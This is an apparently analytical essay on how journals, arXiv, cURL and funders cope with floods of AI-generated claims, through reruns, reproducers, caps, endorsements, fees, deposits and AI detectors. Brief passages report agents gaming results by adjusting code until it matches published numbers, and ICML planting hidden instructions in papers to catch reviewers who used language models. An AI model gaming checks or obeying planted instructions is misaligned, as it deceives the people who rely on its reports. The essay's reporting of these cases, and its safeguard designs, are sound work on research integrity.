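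A harder check than rerunning a paper's code is to change reasonable details of the analysis and see whether the result holds. Brodeur (2026) and a large group of researchers, in *Nature*, did both for papers from journals that require data and code sharing. More than 85% of the claims came out the same when the teams reran the code. In the altered analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. About half of the teams spent between 5 and 20 days on their report. More experienced teams found less robustness, which suggests that a beginner's favourable report is weaker evidence than an expert's.

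### Reruns by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this work. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a workflow that downloads a paper's files, sets up the software it needs, runs the code, and compares the output with the estimates in the paper's regression tables. They applied it to a sample of 384 studies from the three top political science journals. *editorial screening when science is cheap*, a blog post about another paper, reports that one automated reproduction took 14 minutes, while the fastest human team in a comparable project took 40 hours. This comparison comes from a single trial.

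An agent's success rate depends on the task. CORE-Bench, a test that Princeton researchers built from 90 papers, gives the agent each paper's code. When it came out in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of its hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 78%. The figure rose to 95% once he corrected the automatic grading, which had marked many correct answers wrong.

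Rebuilding a result from the paper's text alone is much harder. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to write the code for 20 machine-learning papers themselves, and the best earned 21% of the marks. Doctoral students who spent 48 hours on three of the papers earned 41%. Agents were also poor at judging what they had run. In REPRO-Bench (2025), they rated the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent chose the right rating 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and one built for the task was right 37% of the time. Today's models are far stronger than those tested, so these scores are probably well out of date.

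An agent that can see the published table can easily cheat by adjusting the code until the numbers match. This is a realistic worry, since Epoch AI's agents reran training until they got flattering scores. A journal can guard against it by hiding the published numbers from the agent and having a separate program do the comparison.

### Bug reports with a working demonstration

Software security has already faced a flood of AI-written claims. Someone who reports a security flaw can attach a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Many companies and projects pay for reports of security flaws through bug bounties.

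Only about 5% of the flaws reported to the cURL project in 2025 were real, which shows what happens when reports come without a demonstration. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cURL's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described an AI-written report that cited a nonexistent function, an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. Stenberg had required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them did little, because they could open a new account the next day. In January 2026 cURL received seven reports in sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and Stenberg ended payments for bug reports.

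A rule requiring a reproducer would have caught the invented crash in minutes, because a maintainer could have run the reproducer and seen no crash. A transcript of a debugging session, like Newman's test reports, only describes a demonstration.

Later in 2026 the reports came back in greater numbers, and most of them were accurate. Stenberg now refuses to call them slop, and argues in *ignore the slop* that cURL cannot ignore them because that would leave users exposed to real flaws. The end of the bounty had removed the reward for sending junk, and AI tools had improved a great deal, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the reports' accuracy.

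The best test of what a demonstration achieves came on November 5, when Anthropic's scanning service sent cURL 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance, three were not bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only five (11%) identified a security problem.

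Demonstrations can eliminate most false claims and still leave the maintainers overwhelmed. Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per report, and says better reports take longer. At six hours each, 45 reports would take 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to find five minor flaws. A program can show that a crash happens, but a maintainer still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. cURL has responded by raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Since October 26 it has also asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* explains that the key maintainers were overloaded. Journals that require working code should expect the same problem, because they will receive many correct but unimportant results.

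### Fixing the test before the result

Rerunning code can't reveal how many other analyses the author tried first. Registered reports, which the psychology journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and hundreds of journals now offer, address this by requiring authors to submit their question, method and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the plan is good, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the result. After the study, the reviewers check that the authors followed the plan.

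The effect on published results is probably large. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas, but psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time.

The journal needs a second round of reviewing, perhaps five to ten extra expert hours per paper, but no laboratory. The main burden on authors is delay, as they may wait months before they can start. That seems modest for a check that removes most of the multiple-testing problem.

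The format works only if the result is unknown when the authors submit. An agent that has already searched a public survey such as NHANES can write a convincing plan to look for the strongest link it found. Reviewers would approve the plan and the study would succeed. For existing datasets, it is better to have someone else hold back part of the data until the plan is fixed. Geneticists do something similar when they check a newly found link in a second group of people. This takes days if a suitable second group exists, but can take longer than the original study if one must be recruited.

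### A journal that repeats every reaction

The chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses* has published procedures for making organic compounds since 1921. It accepts a procedure only after an editor's laboratory has carried out each reaction successfully at least twice. Authors have to describe their work in much more detail than in other journals. A yield that varies by more than 10% between runs may be grounds for rejection, since it suggests that something uncontrolled is affecting the reaction.

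Between 1982 and 2005 the editors rejected about 12% of submissions because they could not reproduce them. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) reports that an editorial by the chemist Rick Danheiser later put the rate at 3 to 5%. For 2010 to 2016 the figure was 7.5%. These authors knew that someone would repeat their work, and the editors had already screened their proposals. Procedures in ordinary journals, where nobody checks them, very likely fail more often.

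If a procedure has three steps and each takes two days, running everything twice takes a chemist 12 working days. The journal publishes a few dozen procedures a year, so checking them would take about two chemists working full time. A small journal whose editors run well-equipped laboratories can manage that. A journal with 5,000 submissions a year would need more than 250 chemists.

Repeating laboratory experiments can take years. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but after eight years it had completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the published descriptions gave enough detail to design a repeat, so the team had to ask the authors for more. AI tools could help by checking before submission that a method includes every quantity, temperature and time.

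### Predicted crystals

Materials science faced an early flood of AI-generated claims in November 2023, when Google DeepMind published GNoME, an AI system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. By then, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This shows that some predictions were right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

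*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, went through the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They didn't need a laboratory to object, because they knew the literature well enough to see that many entries were variations on known compounds.

In the same month, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders to make predicted compounds. They reported making about 40 of these compounds in 17 days. To identify each product, a program first used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. It then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

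Leeman and colleagues (2024) argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought its automated fitting was unreliable and its researchers had overlooked compositional disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random, but prediction software usually assigns each element its own fixed positions. The software may therefore propose an "ordered" compound that looks new when chemists have known the disordered version for years. The two versions can have nearly identical diffraction patterns, especially if the elements scatter X-rays similarly.

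In 2026, after more than two years of argument over what its robots had made in 17 days, the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) that acknowledged concerns about both the identification and the novelty of the compounds. After reanalysing the data, the team stood by 36 of the 40 successes and marked four as inconclusive, which lowered the success rate to 63% of the 57 targets. The team also narrowed "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, which leaves open whether someone had made the compounds before. On that reading, the A-Lab was usefully good at making what it aimed for, but it didn't show that the predictions were discoveries.

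The same mistake happened again with MatterGen, Microsoft's system for proposing new materials. Microsoft demonstrated it with TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which chemists then made in a disordered form, Ta₁⸝₃Cr₂⸝₃O₂. Both formulas have the same proportions of each element. Juelsholt's *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* showed that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. Making a compound proves that it can exist, but a claim of discovery also needs a literature search by someone who understands disordered crystals.

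### Protein designs and hit rates

Protein designs are easier to test because commercial laboratories can make hundreds of small proteins and measure whether each one sticks to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes such a test. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

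The hit rate varied widely between targets. An immune signalling protein called IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 hits, and TrkA for only one. Specialised programs also wrote the amino-acid sequences and picked the most promising candidates, so the hit rate for unfiltered designs was probably lower. Binding is only the first thing a drug has to do, and OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity.

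Other results are in the same broad range. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reached 19% in its original paper. In August Anthropic had Claude run a design campaign using existing specialised tools. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets (Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). The targets and filters differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

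If a journal had received OpenAI's 322 designs without the laboratory results, each would have had about a one in nine chance of working, and an editor couldn't have told from the text which ones worked. The claim "we have designed a protein that binds TrkA" would have been false for about eight in nine of them. The list would still have been valuable, because a laboratory that tested 26 of the designs would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, assuming each had the same chance of binding.

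A known hit rate also gives the editor a prior. An 11% chance is much higher than the 1 in 10,000 that a famous conjecture might get. If a binding test detects 95% of real binders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, its likelihood ratio is 95, and one positive result raises a design's chance of binding from 11% to about 92%. The prior for predicted crystals is lower. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a figure of 2% for the share of more than 50,000 predicted compounds that anyone has made. A positive result from a test of the same quality would raise 2% to only about 66%, so the editor should ask for a second, different test. The 2% is an uncertain prior, since chemists never tried to make most of the compounds on such lists.

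Journals should label predictions as predictions and require a measured hit rate with them. The authors would submit the full list, the editor would pick perhaps 100 entries at random, and the authors would pay an outside laboratory to test those. If five were confirmed, the hit rate for the full list would probably be between 2% and 11%, which is enough for readers to decide whether to pursue the rest. The journal would do about the same amount of work for a list of a thousand as for a list of a million.

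### What machines can check and what they can't

Computing capacity is unlikely to limit reruns. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 papers would need about 2,300 machine hours, or three days on 32 computers. Some papers need far more, especially in machine learning, where the original result may have taken weeks on expensive hardware. Still, if data and code are available, journals have little excuse for not rerunning the analysis. People are needed only when the results don't match or when an author can't share confidential data.

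Laboratory capacity is a much tighter limit. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, working through GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals would take about 310 years. A hundred such laboratories could do it in about three years, but they don't exist, and *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automated synthesis has so far done little to change the overall rate of discovery. Part of the difficulty is that published recipes leave out important details, so a robot following one may fail to make a compound that exists.

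Clinical trials are worse, because automation can't make patients get ill or recover faster. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the median pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on to approve a drug, cost $19 million. If AI systems proposed 10,000 plausible treatments and each went to a trial at that price, the trials would cost $190 billion. Most of the treatments would have to be ruled out earlier by tests in cells or animals, which are quicker but predict effects in people less reliably.

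Checking claims like these is expensive, but an institution can avoid paying for checks that nobody needs. A battery company that wants one particular crystal has good reason to make it, and will know within weeks whether the prediction was right. The other 379,999 predictions can stay in a database, clearly labelled as untested.

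## Limits, endorsements, fees and bans

Institutions can check a claim with a rerun, a laboratory test or a formal proof. They can also screen only the person who sent it, without reading the claim, which takes far less time. The four main ways of doing this are limits, endorsements, fees and bans.

Rationing limits how much each person may submit, whatever the content. It works only if people can't easily get a second identity or borrow someone else's. Endorsement requires an established member to vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer may submit, so it depends on members vouching carefully. A fee discourages people who expect to gain little by submitting, provided the money matters to them. A sanction, usually a temporary ban, punishes people who break the rules, but it deters only those who have a reputation or a future at the institution to lose.

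Limits, endorsements, fees and bans don't show whether a claim is true. Someone with a hopeless theory can stay within the limit, get an endorsement from a friend on the faculty, pay a $100 fee and avoid a ban. These measures may still help with a flood, because much of it comes from people who submit a great many papers, don't read them, or know little about the field. In 2026 arXiv adopted or tightened limits, endorsements and bans, but it does not charge authors.

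### Vouching for newcomers

Until January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institute, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Since 21 January, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. People who have already posted in the relevant section of arXiv are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

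According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, mathematicians can get an automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional email address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student whose supervisor has posted their joint paper can therefore submit the next one alone, but a student whose first paper is entirely their own has to find an endorser.

Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks them to know the newcomer or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject, but they don't have to check that it is correct. Both proofs of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November would easily have been endorsed, since Alpöge was an established number theorist and Masullo had the support of Vakil and Conrad, but an endorsement could not have shown which proof was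 correct.

arXiv says that the system can scale with its growth, and there is something to this. A newcomer needs only one endorsement per field, so the work grows with the number of newcomers, however many papers each goes on to write. If 5,000 newcomers arrive in a month and a careful endorser spends half an hour on each, that is 2,500 hours, none of which falls on moderators. It falls on the endorsers instead. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, gets more requests than before because of generative AI, and now puts each one through three steps, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile.

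Endorsement is weak because a newcomer needs only one endorser to agree. If each endorser has a 2% chance of agreeing without looking properly, a newcomer who writes to 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one who does. arXiv tells newcomers not to send requests in bulk, but it can't see all their emails. Careless endorsers also have little to lose, because arXiv keeps endorsements private and the main penalty is that it may suspend their right to endorse.

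arXiv could count a newcomer's rejected papers against the endorser's own monthly allowance, much as a co-signer has to pay if the borrower doesn't. Endorsers would take more care, but many professors would probably stop vouching for anyone they hadn't taught.

### A year's ban for unread papers

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the model. According to 404 Media, the penalty is a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take the authors' papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

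The Next Web reports that an arXiv moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. In practice the penalty seems milder than announced. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year suspension, that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and that it typically lifts this restriction after three peer-reviewed papers. Every co-author who agreed to be on the paper shares the blame, but arXiv leaves collaborations of thousands to find and punish whoever posted it.

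Dietterich's reason was that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is right for a paper whose results rest on the author's word, because someone who didn't notice an invented reference may not have noticed invented data. But the statement is too strong for a paper whose main claim a program can check. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would still be valid if half the paper's references were invented. arXiv combines two separate decisions, whether to punish the author and whether to refuse the claim.

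An obvious objection to a ban is that it catches only careless authors. The Next Web cites an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found at least one invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At that last rate, about 146 of arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September, or 0.4%, would have contained an invented reference, so even finding every one would catch a modest number of papers. The rate in computer science may well be much higher. But an author can avoid the ban, without fixing any errors in the paper's argument, by having a second model check the references and delete comments the first model left in the text.

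Enforcement also takes time, and Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can keep up. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv each year, and expects judging cases and answering appeals to be onerous. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change.

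A ban deters authors more when they have more to lose. Suppose that checking a paper properly takes five hours, and that a year without arXiv would be as bad for the author as losing 500 hours of work. Checking is then worthwhile if the author sees more than a 1% chance of being banned. Selective enforcement may therefore be enough for an established physicist. But a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers, can switch to another name. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the ban because it is aimed mainly at them, though it will probably deter them least. Submitters can also use other people's names, and Sigurðsson says that outsiders have listed whole collaborations as authors without telling them.

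arXiv's ban is harder to evade than cURL's because a banned author who wants to start again under a new name needs a new endorser. A banned cURL reporter could open a new account the next day.

### Two papers a month

arXiv's moderators could already limit prolific authors at their own discretion, Gault reports. On 1 October 2026 arXiv replaced this with a fixed limit for everyone. theHigherGeometer (2026) summarised the main terms on Mastodon, a social network, and 闻乐 (2026) described the finer points for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI:

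- Each submitter may make two new submissions per calendar month, counted across all subjects together.
- Rejected submissions count, because moderators have spent time on them. Papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them do not count.
- A paper counts only against the person who submits it, and not against the co-authors.
- Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once, a limit that dates from 2024.
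- There are no exceptions for conference deadlines.

A separate rule limits revisions of a paper to one a week after the fifth version. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate for authors who use AI.

In the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but the increase alone does not show that the cap had no effect.

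One month can't show whether the cap reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. arXiv passed 30,000 submissions a month for the first time in March, which implies growth of about 5% a month up to September. One more month at that rate would have brought about 42,400 papers, almost exactly the number that arrived. But October is often a busy month. In 2024 submissions rose from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October, and the same percentage rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000. On that comparison, the cap kept out roughly a tenth of the papers.

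The total is also a poor measure of whether arXiv is achieving its aim of saving moderators' time. If 5,800 decent papers had replaced 4,000 hopeless ones, the total would have risen by about as much as it did, but moderators would have been much better off. The numbers of rejections and support tickets over several months would be a better measure.

### Why the cap need not bind

A limit per person reduces total submissions much only if many people exceed it. Suppose 31,000 people submit 40,000 papers: 26,000 people send one each, 4,000 send two, and 1,000 send six. A cap of two papers per person would stop 4,000 papers, or 10% of the total. If submissions then grew by 40% a year, they would return to 40,000 within four months.

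A monthly limit per person does not cap the total number of submissions. If 200,000 people are entitled to submit, a limit of two papers each allows 400,000 a month, ten times what arXiv receives. The limit restrains a few people with very productive software, but it does nothing about a very large number of people who each send one or two papers they would not have written before.

Even the few people a submission limit affects can often get round it. An astronomer predicted on the blog telescoper (2026) that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit. Five people who always work together can post ten papers a month. Avasthi notes that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill can do this just as well.

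The limit looks odd when applied to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. One employee would have needed 361 months, or about thirty years, to post them all on arXiv, while 361 employees could have done it in one month.

arXiv could close this gap by counting every author, but that would punish collaboration. ATLAS, an experiment at CERN with about 3,000 authors, publishes roughly a hundred papers a year, and most of them would break the limit. Splitting each paper among its authors, so that a five-author paper costs each of them a fifth of a submission, sounds fairer but achieves little. Five regular collaborators could still post ten papers a month, and everyone would have a reason to add names.

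A limit that counts everyone in charge is easier to apply when an application has only a few leaders. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, and an application counts against every principal investigator it names. NIH had noticed some investigators submitting large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI tools, including one who submitted more than 40 in a single round. A laboratory could still submit a seventh application under a junior colleague's name, but that colleague would then be in charge of the money, which most laboratory heads would hesitate to allow. Few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the limit curbs extreme cases without reducing the rest of the workload.

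### Honest people who write a lot

Avasthi's strongest complaint is that the limit burdens the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, or a student may want to post the chapters of a thesis. Paper mills can plan around the limit more easily than these researchers can. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output.

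arXiv's monthly limit delays most affected submitters by a few weeks. This hurts them if a rival is about to publish, but the most prolific submitters were already delaying everyone else's papers. A yearly limit of 24 papers would have allowed the same total without delaying the laboratory that had three papers ready in one month. arXiv presumably preferred a monthly limit because moderators have to deal with bursts of submissions.

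Counting rejected papers toward the cap is harder to defend when the papers make implausible claims. An author with three papers ready and two submissions left will send the two that moderators are most likely to accept. If two are routine, each with a 5% chance of rejection, and the third makes a strange claim that moderators would reject 40% of the time, the author will hold back the third, perhaps permanently. Avasthi objects that the rule encourages people to censor themselves. arXiv generally wants them to, since most of what they hold back will be weak. But authors can't always tell a weak paper from a surprising one, and the cap discourages both.

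### Fees and deposits

The *American Economic Review* has long charged authors a few hundred dollars to submit a paper. AI conferences used to be free to submit to, but the organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per paper and promised to spend the money on reviewing. They waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. A group that submitted twenty papers paid up to $2,000.

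Fees matter more now than they did before AI. When a paper took 200 hours to write, a $100 fee would have deterred hardly anyone. If a paper takes an afternoon, the fee may be a bigger burden than the writing, and someone who submits fifty papers has to pay $5,000. Patent offices have always had this protection because they charge filing fees.

A fee does much less to deter bold claims, because a sincere amateur will pay $100, particularly for a chance at a million-dollar prize. It doesn't cover the cost of checking either, since $100 for 20 hours of expert time is $5 an hour. Some authors also can't afford it, so any fee needs waivers, and people will apply for them.

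A refundable deposit would deal with some of this. Suppose the hypothetical academy pays its experts $100 an hour and asks for a deposit of $2,000, the price of a full check, which it returns if the claim holds up. If one claim in a hundred is sound, the academy refunds one deposit and keeps 99, enough to pay for 99 of every 100 checks. Someone with a correct proof loses only the use of the money for a few months. The deposit wouldn't deter people who sincerely believe a mistaken claim, but it would pay for the expert's time.

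If the academy kept the deposits on claims it found to be wrong, it would earn money by finding fault, so someone else would have to decide the many disputed cases. For example, the proof that Wiles announced in 1993 contained an error that was fixed sixteen months later, and it isn't obvious whether he or the academy would have been entitled to a deposit. The number of experts is also limited, however well the academy pays. A sponsor could put up the deposit for an outsider who can't afford it, and would then be endorsing the claim at the risk of losing money.

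Few if any journals have tried deposits, but British elections have used them for more than a century. From 1918 a candidate for Parliament had to put down £150, which was returned only if they won more than an eighth of the votes. Inflation reduced the deposit's value, and in 1985 Parliament raised it to £500 and lowered the threshold to 5%. In 2024 a record 4,515 people stood. Some candidates evidently regard £500 as a fair price for the publicity, and some people submitting implausible theories might too. Checking a wrong proof can take an expert a week, far more work than adding a candidate to a ballot paper, so the deposit for a proof would have to be much larger to cover it.

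### Paying in reviews

Institutions can also require people who submit work to review other submissions. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, receives far more requests for observing time than it can grant. Since 2021 it has required most applicants to review ten other proposals for each one they submit, and it rejects the proposals of those who don't. The number of reviews therefore grows with the number of proposals.

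AI conferences have moved in the same direction. CVPR, a computer vision conference, required authors to review in 2025, and its organisers rejected 19 papers they would otherwise have accepted because an author of each had reviewed irresponsibly. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because an author of each had used a language model for reviewing after agreeing not to. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the papers under review that only a model would follow.

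The ICML case shows that an institution can make people review but can't easily make them review well, and AI has made an empty review as easy to produce as an empty paper. Compulsory reviewing works for ALMA because nearly everyone who asks for time on a radio telescope is an astronomer. If a thousand amateurs each sent a journal a proof of a famous conjecture, and each had to referee three others, the journal would receive 3,000 reports, and an expert would have to read them to find out which were worth anything.

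### Strangers with a true claim

In January 2026, a few days before arXiv tightened its endorsement rule, an independent researcher asked it to change the rule for people without institutional contacts. The researcher proposed a provisional route, with arXiv holding a newcomer's paper until someone internally had looked at it. According to *Open Letter* (2026), the researcher's own account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions", even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

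arXiv's usual answer is that people who can't get an endorsement may still post papers on their own websites or send them to journals. That is true, but hardly anyone reads an unknown person's website, and journals are running out of reviewers. A provisional route would also need moderators to look at the papers, and moderators' time is what arXiv is short of.

The best-known success of informal endorsement is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who wrote to three Cambridge mathematicians about his results. Two did nothing, but the third, G. H. Hardy, received a letter in 1913 and recognised that some of the formulas had to be true. If Hardy had also done nothing, nobody would know about the case.

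Until recently, there was little risk that arXiv's endorsement rule would turn away a true claim. But now that AI can find correct proofs, the sender's standing is a much weaker sign of whether a proof is right. An endorser who has never met the sender, and knows that the sender doesn't understand the proof, would reasonably refuse. The rule will therefore turn away more true claims as the models improve, without arXiv noticing.

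### Applying the three tests

The table applies the three tests from earlier. Its last column concerns a true claim from somebody without contacts.

| Mechanism | Who does the work | How a false claim gets through | A stranger's true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Endorsers, once per newcomer and field | One careless or friendly endorser | May never get in |
| One-year ban | Moderators and staff, for each case | The author removes the obvious signs | Safe if the author checked the paper |
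| Monthly cap | Software | The author stays under the limit | Gets past the cap, perhaps a month late |
| Fee | The submitter pays | The author pays | Gets in if the author can pay |
| Refundable deposit | Experts, paid mostly out of lost deposits | The expert misses the mistake | Gets a full check if someone puts up the money |
| Compulsory reviewing | The submitters | Poor reviewers | Depends on the same reviewers |

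The cap and the fee need almost no work per paper, so they will still function at ten times the volume, but the institution will still have too many papers if enough people each send a few. The ban gets harder to administer as the number of offenders grows. The deposit is the only one of the six measures that always leads to a proper examination of the claim, but journals have hardly tried it.

Endorsement does the most to keep strangers out, so it is the most useful of these measures against spam and the most harmful to an unknown person with a correct result. arXiv could remove much of that harm by exempting papers whose main claim a program can check, such as those with a Lean proof of an already agreed statement or a counterexample that software can test in seconds. These papers needn't count toward the limit of two submissions a month either, since checking their main claims takes a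 moderator almost no time.

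## Letting AI do the screening

Most papers contain no formal proof or quick calculation that a program can test, so somebody has to read them. A language model can read a paper in minutes for less than a dollar, and institutions have started using them for three jobs. A detector estimates whether an AI system wrote the text. An error-finder looks for specific mistakes, such as a wrong formula. An AI reviewer judges whether the paper is good enough to accept. These jobs are easy to confuse, but a tool that does one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

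### Detecting AI-written text

The best commercial detectors rarely flag text that people wrote without AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only one detector, Pangram, could keep false positives to at most 1 human text in 200 without losing accuracy. BFI's 2025 brief of the same title, on the same study, adds that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

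In 2026 Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 people had written before ChatGPT came out. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), as The Decoder reported. The true false-positive rate for Pangram and GPTZero is therefore probably below 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly all plain AI text, but they caught less of the text in which the AI had imitated a particular author's style.

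*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on scientific prose. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 versions of language models rewrite PNAS abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

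Detectors can fail each time a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on Meta's earlier models, and it caught 99% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next model. An institution could run a separate detector for every model, but the false positives add up. Each of 23 detectors flagged 1% of human abstracts, and together they flagged 11.9%.

Papers that people write and AI systems polish are harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After polishing, Pangram flagged 64% of these and GPTZero 38%. They then ran the AI-written versions through software sold for evading detectors, and each detector flagged fewer than 4%.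 A researcher who openly uses AI to polish her English is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who uses evasion software to cheat.

Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% of the originals, with rates of 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of these authors had probably used AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were mistakes. The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts an institution counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only outright "AI" verdicts. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well, and accepting less confident ones, raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

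Some institutions already reject papers on the evidence of AI detectors. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers of its position paper track ran a detector on about 970 submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, and asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in another 123. If the detector, Pangram, is as accurate on whole papers as it was on PNAS abstracts, it probably flagged at most one or two papers written entirely by people. Position papers argue for their authors' opinions, so it was reasonable for the organisers to care who had written them, but readers of a theorem or a measurement mainly want to know whether it is correct.

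### Why origin says less about truth

Suppose 20% of the human-written claims in some field are right, compared with 2% of the AI-written ones. The odds of being right are 1 to 4 for a human claim and 1 to 49 for an AI claim, so a perfect detector of AI writing would separate two groups whose odds differ by a factor of about 12. If a new model's claims are right 15% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.4. The detector would be just as accurate, but its results would barely help an editor judge whether a claim is true. If AI claims became right more often than human ones, being flagged as AI-written would be evidence in a paper's favour.

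Detectors also respond to wording rather than ideas. A detector will probably miss an AI system's proof that a mathematician has written up in her own words, and it may well flag a chemist who did every measurement himself but had a model fix his grammar. When two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis came out on the same day, a detector would have favoured the prose proof, which now has unresolved problems.

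### Finding specific errors

Tools that find errors are more useful to an editor, because whether a proof contains a mistake doesn't depend on who wrote it. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built one with GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. One pass listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictory numbers, and ignored novelty and style. A second pass tried to remove false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and cost less than $0.50 per paper to run.

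The researchers checked all 316 reports on 60 of the papers, confirming 263 (83%) as real mistakes and rejecting 53 as false alarms. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. One paper that had passed peer review at a leading conference contained an invalid step that undermined three of its four main theoretical results. The researchers did the checking themselves, and they chose papers in which the system had already reported something serious, so the share of real mistakes may be different elsewhere.

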